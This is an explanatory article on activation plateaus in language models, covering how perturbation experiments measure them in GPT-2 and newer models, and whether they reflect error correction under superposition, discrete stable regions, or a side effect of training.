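# Whether activation plateaus indicate error-correcting or discretized internal representations in language models

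## What an activation plateau is and how it is measured

An activation plateau is a region around one of a language model's internal states where small changes to that state barely affect the model's later computation. Researchers find one by stopping the model partway through processing a text, changing the vector of numbers it holds at that point, and letting it finish. The prediction stays nearly the same until the change reaches a certain size, then shifts abruptly. Most methods in interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, describe an internal state as a sum of many parts, each of which can be a little stronger or weaker. Plateaus do not obviously fit that description, and researchers disagree about what the abrupt shift means.

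### Layers, features and superposition

A language model takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Nearly all current models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which was used in most of the early plateau experiments, has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers.

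Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP block, which passes each token's vector separately through a wide layer of nonlinear units. Each block adds its output to the token's vector, so every token position carries a running total through the layers, called the residual stream. The value of the residual stream at one layer and one position is an activation. Before each block, layer normalization rescales the activation to a standard size, so the block responds much more to the activation's direction than to its length. After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final position into one score per possible token (the logits), and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

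A feature is a property of the input that the model represents and uses: that the text is in French, say, or that its subject is a woman. The linear representation hypothesis holds that each feature has its own direction in activation space and that an activation is approximately a weighted sum of such directions. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, write it as

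x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where dᵢ is the unit vector for feature i, fᵢ(x) is the strength of that feature in the activation x, and b is a constant offset.

A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably needs far more features than that. Superposition is the hypothesis that the model represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not quite perpendicular. The overlap between these directions causes interference. If two feature directions have a cosine of 0.1, a feature of strength 10 along one causes a false reading of 1 along the other. A few such readings do little harm, but later layers compute new features from the old ones. If they do so while the features remain in superposition (computation in superposition), small errors can lead to larger ones. Error correction, or noise suppression, is any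 mechanism that removes these errors before they accumulate.

Nobody knows a model's true features, so researchers usually estimate them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry is called an SAE latent. Estimates of how many are active at once vary. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, used a rough figure of 100 active features out of 20,000. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, later counted about 21 active latents in the early activations that their SAE reconstructed well.

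### The procedure

The measurement itself needs no SAE and no list of features. It goes as follows.

1. Run the model on a prompt. Store the activation at an early layer, at the last token, and store the final result.
2. Make an altered copy of that activation.
3. Run the model on the same prompt again, but overwrite the activation with the altered copy when the computation reaches that layer.
4. Let the remaining layers run as usual and record how far the result has moved.
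5. Repeat with larger and larger alterations, and plot the movement against their size.

The last token is the natural place because the model predicts the next token from that position. Altering the activation at an early layer leaves as many layers as possible to act on the change. For this reason, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, by default alter the activation at layer 2 and measure at the second-to-last layer.

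Two measures of movement are common. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the model's original next-token probabilities p with the new ones q:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(t) log [p(t)/q(t)]

with the sum running over all tokens t. It is zero when the two distributions agree. The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between the original and the new activation at a late layer.

### Straight lines, rotations and interpolations

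The altered copy can come about in several ways, and the choice affects what a curve means.

The simplest perturbation follows a straight line, x + αd, adding a growing amount of some direction d. Heimersheim and Mendel scaled d to the length of the original activation and varied α from 0 to 1. Giglemiani and colleagues took 100 steps of length 0.5, for a total of 50, at a layer where activations typically have a length of about 56. A straight path changes the vector's length as well as its direction, which matters despite layer normalization. Each block normalizes its input, but the unnormalized vector continues through the residual stream, so a very long activation is far larger than anything the blocks add to it. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) tried straight paths in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* but abandoned them because, far along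 the line, the layers did little more than add a constant vector.

Rotation avoids the problem by holding the length fixed. In the notation of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, an activation **a** rotated by an angle α toward a direction **d** becomes

**a**(α) = cos α · **a** + sin α · ‖**a**‖ · **d**⊥/‖**d**⊥‖

where **d**⊥ is the part of **d** perpendicular to **a**. At 0° the activation is untouched, at 90° nothing of it remains, and at 180° it has become its own opposite. The size of the alteration is now an angle, which allows a compact summary of a whole curve: the plateau-breaking angle, the smallest rotation at which the response passes a set threshold. Heimersheim and Mendel used a KL divergence of 0.5 as their threshold. Other groups chose differently, so their angles are not comparable from one paper to the next.

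Interpolation starts from two real activations, A and B, and moves from one to the other: A + α(B − A), with α from 0 to 1. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took prompts that differ only in their last word, such as "The house at the end of the street was" followed by "very" or by "in", and recorded the output at 50 points along the way. For this pair the curve was flat near the start, jumped, and was flat again near the end. For some other pairs it was close to a straight line. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, used a curved path instead of a straight one, so that the vector would not become unusually short halfway, and plotted a relative distance,

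‖x − x_A‖ / (‖x − x_A‖ + ‖x − x_B‖)

where x is the output at some point on the path and x_A and x_B are the outputs for the two prompts. This is 0 when the output matches that of the first prompt and 1 when it matches that of the second. The narrow stretch in which it climbs is the plateau boundary.

Interpolation and rotation measure somewhat different things. Rotating a real activation toward a random direction moves it into parts of the space that no text may ever produce, and measures how far it can move before the output changes substantially. Interpolation ends at another real activation, so it can show two plateaus and the boundary between them. Researchers who use interpolation tend to speak of stable regions, which are areas of activation space where the output is nearly the same.

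### The experiment in GPT-2 small

The idea of looking for plateaus came from mathematical toy models of computation in superposition, which seemed to need some form of error correction. Heimersheim and Mendel, working at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reasoned that if language models had such a mechanism, real activations should be robust to small random perturbations.

They ran GPT-2 small on 10-token sequences from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and altered the residual stream just before the second layer at the last token. For comparison, they drew random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations. They then rotated both toward random directions. The KL divergence barely changed for real activations until the rotation reached about 40°, but it rose immediately for the random vectors.

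A 40° rotation moves the tip of a vector of length 56 by 2 × 56 × sin 20°, or about 38. Two activations at this layer are typically about 40 apart by Giglemiani and colleagues' figures, and about 50 apart by Heimersheim and Mendel's. The network therefore tolerates random changes nearly as large as the difference between the activations of two unrelated texts, so the "small" changes in the usual description of plateaus can be much larger than rounding errors.

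The 40° figure in this interim report describes plotted curves and has no error bar. The report lists as a limitation that the result might amount to "GPT2 is weird if you go off distribution". Later that year, Giglemiani and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,000 perturbations from each kind of starting point, this time using straight lines and L2 distance. They counted the steps until the distance after the last layer passed 20. Perturbations from real activations again took more steps than those from random ones, though the two distributions overlapped.

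### Why the random baseline must resemble real activations

This experiment depends on the random vectors used for comparison, and a poor choice can produce a spurious result. Real activations vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along others, and their coordinates are correlated. The covariance matrix records these variances and correlations. An isotropic random vector, which favours no direction, ignores them and puts much of its length along directions where real activations hardly vary. Changes along those directions have little effect on the output. Heimersheim and Mendel found that isotropic directions changed the output much less than covariance-matched ones, and Lee and Heimersheim confirmed this on about two million tokens at layer 6 of the same model.

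A poorly chosen baseline can make a perturbation look unusually harmful. In *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, Gurnee (2024) found that replacing activations with their SAE reconstructions changed the model's predictions far more than replacing them with random vectors at the same distance from the original activations. One of the explanations he suggested was that random vectors are a bad baseline because activation space is not isotropic. When Lee and Heimersheim reran the test with covariance-matched directions, most of the gap closed. It nearly vanished at layer 6, although other layers differed.

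Lee and Heimersheim also found a flaw in the earlier plateau report. Heimersheim and Mendel had used the difference between a target and the original activation as their direction. A straight step in such a direction partly erases the original, and erasing has a larger effect than adding. Lee and Heimersheim therefore recommend using the difference between two other random activations. This problem affects rotations less, because the formula above uses only the part of the direction perpendicular to the original, and every rotation by the same angle removes the same share of the original.

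For the plateau, it matters that the artificial activations used as starting points match the mean and covariance of real ones. If they had been isotropic, they could have responded quickly just because their coordinates had the wrong spread. Matching the mean and covariance rules out that explanation, so something else about real activations must account for the difference. The match is still loose, because a normal distribution is a single smooth cloud, whereas real activations probably form clusters.

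Work on newer models suggests that the contrast between real and random activations is less simple than it looked in GPT-2 small. Finlayson and colleagues rotated activations in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B and measured how much the output changed per degree. Sensitivity was low around real activations, but also around random activations with matched covariance. The two kinds differed in that the output changed rapidly along part of the path between two real activations, but not between two random ones. The height of this barrier separated real from random pairs with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.98, depending on the model, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These measurements spanned only a few layers, while the GPT-2 experiment spanned eleven, so the two findings do not directly contradict each other. Still, flatness around a single activation is weaker evidence of special structure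 than a boundary between two.

### Why KL and L2 curves look different

The same perturbation can look like a clean step in one measure and like a bent line in the other. Part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose an alteration shifts the logits by tδ, where δ is a fixed list of shifts, one per token, and t is the size. For small t,

KL ≈ ½ t² Var(δ)

with the variance taken over tokens according to their original probabilities. Halve the alteration and the KL divergence falls to a quarter. A KL curve therefore starts out flat in any smooth model, with or without a plateau. L2 distance grows in proportion to t at first, so it starts with a slope.

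Giglemiani and colleagues found that KL divergence still traced a step-like curve when they altered the activation at the very end of the model, where no layers were left to correct anything. In L2 distance, the stretch before the jump rose in a straight line, more steeply for some perturbations than for others. On the way toward random targets, the jump also came earlier in L2 distance, where the steepest point was at step 52 of 100 on average, compared with step 59 in KL divergence. They used L2 distance for their main results.

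So the shape of one KL curve is weak evidence, and "flat" has to mean "less steep than further out" or "less steep than the baseline". The comparison between real and random starting points is still valid, because the quadratic start affects both. In reply to a comment on their report, Heimersheim also described a check on its other result, which concerned the direction of the perturbation. When the perturbation was applied at the twelfth layer instead of the second, the difference between directions disappeared, so the final conversion into probabilities does not seem to create such differences by itself.

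### Larger models, and three readings

Plateaus also appear in models other than GPT-2. Janiak and colleagues found flat stretches and sharp boundaries in OLMo and Qwen2 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They mention similar results for the GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama families, with Gemma as an exception. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim have since reported plateaus in six models of up to about 9 billion parameters, including Gemma-2-9B, so the exception does not hold for the whole Gemma family.

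There are three main readings of what the plateaus are.

One possible explanation is error correction, in which later layers suppress the interference that superposition causes. Plateaus should then be shorter along the direction of a single feature than along a mixture of features, because a mechanism that suppressed features as well as noise would destroy the signal.

Another possibility is that plateaus mark discrete internal states. The model would sort activations into a limited number of regions, and later layers would use only which region an activation is in. Differences between activations in the same region should then carry almost no information to later layers, whatever the direction of those differences.

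The remaining possibility is that plateaus are a by-product of training and architecture, because a network that has learned to produce similar outputs for similar inputs will respond weakly to changes near its training data. If so, plateaus should appear even in networks that have more dimensions than features and no separate categories to distinguish.

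## The case that plateaus are error correction

On the error-correction reading, a deep network that computes in superposition has to remove interference along the way, or the errors would build up over the layers and overwhelm the signal. A mechanism that removes these small errors will also remove small perturbations added by a researcher, so a plateau is the range of perturbations that the mechanism can remove.

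### How interference grows

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, worked out much of the theory. Their features take only the values 0 (off) and 1 (on). There are m features in a network of width d, with m larger than d, and any one input switches on at most s of them, a small number. They count feature k as linearly represented with interference ε if some direction rₖ gives a reading within ε of the true value on every input:

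|rₖ · a(x) − fₖ(x)| < ε

where a(x) is the activation and fₖ(x) is 0 or 1.

This is stricter than the standard definition, which only requires that a flat surface separate the activations where the feature is on from those where it is off. Hänni and colleagues show that a feature can meet the standard definition and still be useless to the next layer. Suppose activations fill a square, with one feature on in the right half and another in the upper half. Both features are separable, but no MLP layer of any width can produce a separable version of "both are on". Activations on either side of a dividing line can be arbitrarily close together, and a layer with finite weights cannot put a fixed distance between them. Computing with features therefore requires a gap between off and on, which interference narrows.

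How fast it narrows depends on the computation. A ReLU unit outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. One ReLU can compute whether two features are both on, as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). If both inputs are too high by e, the output is too high by 2e. An error of 0.01 that doubles at every layer reaches 0.64 after six layers, and a feature that is off can then have a higher value than one that is on. This is a worst case, because errors of opposite sign partly cancel, but Hänni and colleagues also warn that error may grow exponentially when they stack their own computing layers.

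Those layers compute the AND of every pair of features with far fewer neurons than there are pairs. Each neuron is connected to a small random set of features and fires if at least two of them are on. Averaging the neurons connected to both features in a pair shows whether both are on. Other features in the same sets add interference, but the averaging keeps it small as long as few features are on. The number of neurons grows roughly as √m, even if the inputs are already in superposition. Hänni and colleagues also prove that a wide enough layer with random weights does much the same thing, which makes it plausible that real networks compute in superposition too. They don't prove this for error correction, which needs a purpose-built layer.

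### The error-correction layer

The purpose-built layer goes between each pair of consecutive computing layers. It receives m features packed into d dimensions with some interference, and returns the same features in d dimensions with less interference.

1. Give every feature a new code, which is a random set of neurons. Each neuron joins the code with probability 1/√(ds) and gets a random sign, plus or minus. A feature ends up with about √(d/s) neurons, and a neuron serves about m/√(ds) features.
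2. Read every feature along its old direction. Each reading is wrong by at most ε.
3. Send each reading, with the right signs, to the neurons in that feature's new code, and let each neuron add up what it receives. Steps 2 and 3 are both linear, so one d × d weight matrix does both, and the layer never needs a separate neuron for each of the m features.
4. Round each neuron's total to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2.
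5. Rescale the result, so that an active feature again reads about 1.

Without interference, each total in step 3 would be a whole number, the signed count of active features in that neuron's set. For most neurons it would be 0. Interference adds the errors of all m/√(ds) features, but their signs are random, so they largely cancel and leave an error of about ε · (m/√(ds))^(1/2). If this is below 1/3, rounding removes it entirely.

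The rounding uses ordinary ReLUs. One step of the staircase is

3 · [ReLU(x − 1/3) − ReLU(x − 2/3)]

which stays at 0 until x reaches 1/3, climbs to 1 at x = 2/3, and then stays at 1. Several such steps side by side give a staircase that is flat around every whole number in its range.

Some error does survive. Two active features may share a neuron, and its total then mixes the two. This leaves interference of about √(s/d) in the new readings, however large the original interference was, provided it was within the limit:

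input interference < K · d^(1/4) / (m^(1/2) · s^(1/4))

output interference ≤ C · log d · √(s/d)

Here C is a constant and K varies only slowly with d. The more features there are, the less interference the layer can tolerate. When m is close to d^1.5 and few features are on, the input limit and the output error are both about 1/√d, so the layer reduces the error by at most a logarithmic factor. That value of m is roughly the most features the construction can handle. Hänni and colleagues alternate the two kinds of layer to imitate any sufficiently sparse logical circuit of L layers with a network of 2L layers. The network's width grows as m^(2/3) · s², up to logarithmic factors, and its output is correct on all but a negligible fraction of inputs.

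The proof relies on conditions that a language model may not meet. Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that real features may take more than two values and that many may not be sparse. Their network is also a stack of MLP layers without attention, a residual stream or layer normalization. The bounds hold for large enough d, but Hänni and colleagues don't specify how large.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, built a different network for the same kind of task. It computes pairwise ANDs without error, so its layers can be stacked to any depth. They also proved that, for tasks of this kind, n neurons in a network of any design can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features.

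Hänni and colleagues prove that the rounding step is sufficient, but neither paper proves that every network computing in superposition must contain something like it. The argument that it is necessary is that errors grow without it, but a trained network might limit that growth by other means.

### From rounding to plateaus

If a perturbation just before such a layer changes no neuron's total by 1/3 or more, the layer removes it. A perturbation along a single inactive feature moves all the neurons in that feature's code together. The layer's output stays the same until the reading reaches 1/3, and by 2/3 the feature is fully on. The response is flat, then steep, then flat again, much like the curves from interpolation experiments.

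This layer removes small changes along a feature direction, just as it does in any other direction, but a much smaller change is enough to reach the threshold along a feature direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call this feature-specific error correction and have since looked for it in six language models by comparing single directions with mixtures.

Heimersheim and Mendel had already applied the idea to GPT-2. They estimated that roughly 100 of 20,000 features are active, so a random perturbation should add a little noise to very many inactive features without bringing any of them to its threshold. A perturbation toward another real activation should involve only a couple of hundred features and cross a threshold sooner, and one along a single feature should cross sooner still. As a quick check of whether random perturbations affect that many features, Heimersheim fed random directions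 to an SAE. They activated anywhere from 10 to 20,000 latents, most often around 30, though he was unsure whether the SAE's encoder was the right tool. He has also become less confident that the model is more sensitive in directions toward real activations, because of baseline effects that he and Lee found later.

Hänni and colleagues describe the plateaus in GPT-2 as "weak evidence" for an error-correcting mechanism. Lawrence Chan, a co-author, has objected that a well-trained model should have plateaus with or without superposition. Heimersheim agreed that plateaus cannot be used to distinguish the two cases, but argued that something in the layers must still suppress the perturbation, even if only ReLUs that do not respond below a threshold.

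### A worked illustration

An idealised example with made-up numbers shows how the argument is supposed to work. A network has 20,000 features with random directions of length 1. Each feature is either off or at strength 1, and the network treats it as on if its reading exceeds 0.5.

In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by 1/√4096, or 1/64. With 20 features active, each inactive feature receives 20 contributions of random sign, which typically add up to an interference of √20/64, or about 0.07. The threshold is about seven times that, so practically no inactive feature crosses it.

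Pushing the activation by 0.5 along one inactive feature brings that feature's reading to the threshold. A push in a random direction changes a typical reading by only 1/64 of the push's length, and the most affected of the 20,000 readings by about four times as much. A random push must therefore be roughly 8 long before any inactive feature crosses the threshold, or about 6.5 counting the interference already present. Both lengths exceed that of the activation itself, which is about 4.5.

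Rotations give a similar contrast. Turning the activation 6° toward an inactive feature is enough to switch that feature on. Turning it toward a random direction doesn't switch on any feature at any angle, because the total length stays the same and the interference stays near 0.07. The active features fade instead. The first of the 20 drops below the threshold at around 50°, and their average reading falls to 0.5 at 60°.

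GPT-2 small showed a plateau of about 40°, but the resemblance means little because the same calculation fails at GPT-2's size. With 768 dimensions and 100 active features, the typical interference is √(100/768), or 0.36, so about 8% of the inactive features cross the threshold by accident.

| Dimensions | Active features | Typical interference | False crossings among 20,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
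| 4,096 | 20 | 0.07 | practically none |
| 768 | 21 | 0.17 | about 25 |
| 768 | 100 | 0.36 | about 1,650 |

The middle row uses the lower count of active latents that Giglemiani and colleagues found in GPT-2, and even in that row false features outnumber true ones. Such a model would have no clean state for error correction to restore. If GPT-2 does correct errors, it must have some structure that the simple picture leaves out.

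A cleverer choice of directions would not be enough. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, discuss a lower bound on interference that holds for every set of F directions in d dimensions and every linear way of reading them. The average squared overlap is at least

(F − d) / (d(F − 1))

For 20,000 features in 768 dimensions, the lower bound on squared overlap corresponds to a typical overlap of 0.035, and random directions already achieve 0.036. Features in real dictionaries overlap slightly more than random directions do. Borobia and colleagues examined 40 published matrices from five model families, most of them SAE dictionaries, and all exceeded the bound by 0.6% to 20%.

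However, the bound averages over all pairs of features equally, including pairs that hardly ever occur together. A model could let those pairs overlap heavily, such as a feature for Finnish grammar and one for Python syntax, and keep features that often occur together nearly perpendicular. The interference that actually arises would then be smaller than with random directions. Interference could also be less of a problem if the model has fewer than 20,000 features at the layer in question or uses thresholds other than 0.5.

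### Thresholds make features discrete

After the rounding step, a feature is either on or off, and later layers have no access to its earlier strength. The network's state is then a list of the features that are on. A network with this kind of error correction therefore has discrete internal states, and its plateaus are also consistent with discretized representations.

The error-correction and discretization readings still describe different arrangements. Under error correction, a model with 20 of 20,000 features on has more than 10⁶⁷ possible states. Each state is a sum of feature directions, and its nearest neighbours differ from it by a single feature. A model that sorts activations into a limited number of regions need not have any of this structure.

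The theory favours on/off features because, as Borobia and colleagues point out, a threshold can recover exactly which features are on even when there are more features than dimensions. No linear readout can recover the strengths of that many features without error.

Error correction could also be milder than full rounding. Hänni and colleagues suggest a filter for SAEs that sets a reading to zero if it is smaller than ε and otherwise leaves it unchanged. A language model with such a filter would remove interference on inactive features and keep the strengths of active ones. Small pushes toward inactive features would have little effect on the output, while turning an active feature up or down would change it smoothly. Interference on active features would remain, however, and could still accumulate. Researchers could distinguish this filter from full rounding by varying the strength of an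 active feature, provided they know a true feature.

### Storing features and computing with them

The argument so far depends on the assumption that the network computes in superposition. Most of the evidence for superposition concerns the weaker claim that networks store features this way.

*Toy Models of Superposition*, by Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), presents the best-known toy model of storage. A small network compresses many sparse features into a few dimensions and recovers them with one linear map and a ReLU. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), explains why this works using the smallest possible case, two features in one dimension. A linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. A ReLU can recover both features almost perfectly if they are rarely on, for instance when one uses the positive half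 of the line and the other uses the negative half. Interference then causes errors only on the few inputs where both are on.

This network reads its features only once, at the end, so errors don't build up and a ReLU at the readout is enough to correct them. Adler and Shavit calculate that storing m features can take as few as about log m neurons, while computing them takes far more, at least about √(m log m).

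A language model could therefore hold many features in superposition in its residual stream while each block uses dedicated neurons to process only a few of them. It would then need much less error correction than the theory suggests, perhaps none beyond what an ordinary ReLU provides. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim concede that the evidence for superposition in language models is indirect and comes mainly from the success of SAEs, and that the evidence for computation in superposition had been purely theoretical.

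### Do trained networks compute in superposition?

If researchers could train a small network to compute in superposition, they could examine how it copes with interference, but training one has proved difficult.

In 2025, Braun and colleagues proposed a candidate for computation in superposition, called compressed computation. A network with only 50 neurons has to output the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, most of which are zero at any one time. The obvious strategy is to give 50 inputs a neuron each and ignore the rest, which leads to an average squared error of 0.0833 per active input. The trained network had a lower error and seemed to use all its neurons for all the inputs, which is why it looked like computation in superposition.

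Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a quirk of the set-up. The model of Braun and colleagues first embeds the 100 inputs as random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions, and a residual connection carries them past the neurons to the output. The directions are not quite perpendicular, so each input leaks slightly into the outputs for the others. This has the same effect as changing the task from ReLU(x) to

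ReLU(x) + Mx

where M is a fixed matrix that mixes the inputs. The network could reduce its error by learning part of the mixing, without computing any more ReLUs than it had neurons.

Several tests support this explanation. When Bhagat and colleagues set the mixing matrix M to zero, the network no longer beat the obvious strategy on sparse inputs. With larger random M, the advantage grew, up to a point. When they continued training a network without M after it had learned with M, its error immediately rose back to that of the obvious strategy. The neurons of the network trained with M also read and wrote mostly along M's 50 strongest directions. The explanation is incomplete, though, because a hand-made solution derived from M alone beat the obvious strategy but did not match the trained network.

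A second attempt succeeded by changing how training penalises errors. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) removed the residual connection, and with it the mixing, and replaced the usual squared error (L2 loss) with the fourth power of the error (L4 loss). Under L2 loss, one error of 1 adds 1 to the total, and ten errors of 0.3 add 0.9. Under L4 loss, the single error still adds 1, but the ten small ones add only 0.08. L4 loss therefore penalises a network that ignores half its inputs, and so makes a few large errors, much more heavily than one that handles every input slightly wrongly.

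With L2 loss, their network still learned half the inputs and ignored the rest. With L4 loss, it handled all 100 about equally well, and ignoring half gave a loss about 28 times higher. Exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 gave the same kind of solution. In a separate series of 400 small networks, Borobia and colleagues found that interference was 19 to 32 times the theoretical minimum with L2 loss and almost exactly at the minimum with L4 loss.

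The solution resembles the codes in the theory. Each input activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 sets. To check that the sets identify the inputs, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the activity caused by one input and moved it to the neurons of another. In every case they tried, the network's strongest output was then the one for the second input. A simplified copy of the network, with the same sets but only three adjustable numbers, had a loss 13% higher than the original. Training does not always lead to such compact codes. In *Compressed Computation: Dense Circuits in a Toy Model of the Universal-AND Problem* (2025), one-layer networks learned to compute pairwise ANDs with inputs and outputs that were not in superposition. They spread each computation over as many neurons as possible.

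So training can produce computation in superposition, at least in one layer and with a suitable loss. But language models usually train to predict the next token, not to minimise an L4 loss on their features, and nobody has shown that next-token prediction also favours many small errors over a few large ones.

The L4 network also handles interference without the rounding step used in the layer that Hänni and colleagues designed. Slightly negative weights keep most of the irrelevant neurons inactive. The network also shrinks all its outputs to about 81% of the correct value, which reduces the leakage into outputs that should be zero. When a single input increases from zero, its output rises in a straight line, so there is no plateau of the kind found in language models, where a flat stretch is followed by a jump.

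Error correction would be of little use in this network because it has only one layer, so its errors go straight to the output and no later layer can amplify them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim leave open whether error-correcting layers would appear in a deeper network trained in the same way.

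## The case that plateaus mark discrete internal states

In the theory of error correction, rounding layers discretize each feature separately. The discretization interpretation applies to the activation as a whole, and its best evidence comes from experiments that move from one real activation to another.

### Three meanings of "discrete"

Researchers use "discrete" to describe features, whole activations and the pieces of a piecewise-linear function. Evidence that one of these is discrete is not evidence that the others are.

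A feature is discrete if it is either on or off, or takes one of a few fixed strengths. *Features Emerge as Discrete States* (Miao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports features that come close to this in a model that reconstructs 3D objects. The features came from an SAE trained on the model's representations of 53,000 objects.

An activation as a whole is discrete if it falls into one of many basins. In a language model, a basin is a set of activations that the remaining layers carry to the same result, just as all the rain that falls in a valley ends up in the same river.

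Each ReLU unit in an MLP block switches on at a flat boundary in the block's input space. Together, these boundaries divide the space into flat-sided cells called polytopes. The same units are active throughout a polytope, so the block is exactly linear there. Crossing into the next polytope changes the function's slope but causes no jump in its value. Even a ReLU network with random weights has polytopes, so we can't infer anything about what a network has learned from their existence. Most language models use smoother units and fit this description only approximately.

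Plateaus bear mainly on whether whole activations fall into basins.

### Interpolating between prompts

Janiak and colleagues interpolated between the activations of two prompts, A and B, after the first layer and measured how far each mixture moved the residual stream after the last layer:

d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖

Here F is the rest of the model, run on the first prompt. They then plotted the relative output distance, d(α)/d(1), which is 0 at the first activation and 1 at the second. If the output changes at a constant rate, the plot is a straight line with slope 1. A slope of 10 means the output is changing ten times as fast, so the steepest slope on a curve measures how abrupt the jump is.

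They began with six hand-picked pairs in Qwen2-0.5B.

| Shared beginning | Last words | Shape of the curve |
|---|---|---|
| The house at the end of the street was | very / in | flat, jump, flat |
| He suddenly looked at his watch and realized he | was / had | flat, jump, flat |
| And then she picked up the phone to call | her / him | flat, jump, flat |
| She opened the dusty book and a cloud of | mist / dust | close to a straight line |
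| In the quiet library, students flipped through pages | of / in | close to a straight line |
| The hiker reached the peak and admired the | breathtaking / spectacular | close to a straight line |

For the pairs with a jump, the model's preference between the two prompts' top predictions (for example, "quiet" after "very" and "a" after "in") followed a similar curve, so what the model predicts also changes at the jump. Janiak and colleagues conclude that dissimilar prompts lie in different stable regions and that similar prompts probably share one.

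The researchers repeated the experiment with 1,000 pairs of unrelated 10-token passages from English books, using OLMo models of 1 and 7 billion parameters and Qwen2 models of 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion. In both families, larger models typically had steeper jumps. OLMo models with random weights gave nearly straight lines, and the curves became sharper with training, although this sharpening levelled off earlier in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the larger one. When the researchers interpolated after the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B instead of the first, the curves were smoother but still had a clear jump around the middle.

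To see whether regions were multiplying or their boundaries were becoming sharper, they also looked at flat slices of activation space. Each slice is the plane through three real activations A, B and C. Its points are

X = A + α(B − A) + β(C − P)

where P is the point closest to C on the line through A and B, and α and β run from −0.25 to 1.25. Each point gets a mixture of red, green and blue according to how close its output is to the outputs for A, B and C. In untrained OLMo-7B, the colours blend smoothly into one another. As training proceeds, patches of solid colour appear and the borders between them narrow. In some slices, a region seems to split in two.

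Janiak and colleagues compared stable regions with polytopes using the gates in Qwen2-0.5B. Each unit in the model's MLP blocks has a gate, a number whose sign roughly indicates whether the unit is active. They counted the last-layer gates whose sign differed between the two ends of the path. Typically hundreds or thousands differed, although the output made only one jump. They conclude that stable regions are much larger than polytopes.

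### Classes of states

These findings support describing a language model's computation in terms of regions rather than polytopes. If thousands of units switch along a path but the output changes at only one place, most of the switching makes little difference, and polytopes are far too fine a unit. The case for regions would be stronger if they correspond to differences in meaning.

In one common family of digital chips, any input below 0.8 volts counts as 0 and any input above 2 volts counts as 1, so engineers can describe what a circuit computes without mentioning voltages. If activations in language models fell into similar classes, researchers could describe an activation by naming its class, and a small change in the strength of a feature would matter only if it moved the activation across a boundary.

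The effect of training also supports this account, because it shows that the architecture alone does not produce sharp boundaries. The account is compatible with error correction as well. In the workshop version of the work, *Boundaries of stable regions in activation space of LLMs become sharper with more compute* (2024), Janiak and colleagues suggest that stable regions may contribute to error correction.

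### What follows from the definition alone

A stable region is defined by similar outputs, so saying that activations from different regions lead to different predictions almost restates the definition.

In *Activation Plateaus in Residual Networks*, a proposal for an undergraduate thesis, Nonaka (2026) defines the plateau of an activation as the connected region around it in which the output stays within a distance r of the original output. He proves that increasing r never makes a plateau smaller, and that two plateaus cannot overlap if their ranges of outputs do not. Both results hold for every continuous network, including an untrained one, so such regions can be found in any of these networks.

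The sharpness of the jumps is better evidence for discreteness than the match between regions and predictions, because it determines how much a region's size depends on the tolerance r. On a straight-line curve, a tolerance of 10% of the total change covers 10% of the path, and a tolerance of 90% covers 90%. If the curve is flat except for a jump with a slope of 10 in the middle, the same tolerances cover 46% and 54% of the path. The choice of tolerance then hardly matters, so it makes sense to speak of a region with an edge.

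The measure d(α) includes only the distance from the first prompt's output. When d(α) is flat after the jump, the output stays equally far from that starting point but could still be changing. Shinkle and Heimersheim's measure also includes the distance to the second prompt's output, which reduces this ambiguity but does not remove it.

The gate count has a similar gap, because it does not show where along the path the gates switch. Janiak and colleagues describe it as a weak lower bound, since it covers one layer of 24 and compares only the two ends of the path. On a plateau, the input to the last layer probably changes very little, so most of that layer's gates may switch at the jump. This would match GPT-2 Large, where units switch more densely at plateau boundaries. The count would then show that many polytope boundaries lie close together at the edge of a stable region, not that the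 region contains many polytopes. To show the latter, researchers would need to count the switches within plateaus, preferably in early layers, where the mixtures still differ from one another.

### Meaning or the last word?

Janiak and colleagues also sorted their unrelated pairs by the steepest slope of each curve. Pairs with a maximum slope below 1.2 consistently had the same last token, while pairs above 10 had different ones. They present this as evidence that regions correspond to meaning, but the examples point to a simpler explanation, that the slope depends on whether the last tokens match. In one pair with a nearly straight curve, the passages end in "scratched the varnish from the" and "content to produce the", and have little in common except the word "the".

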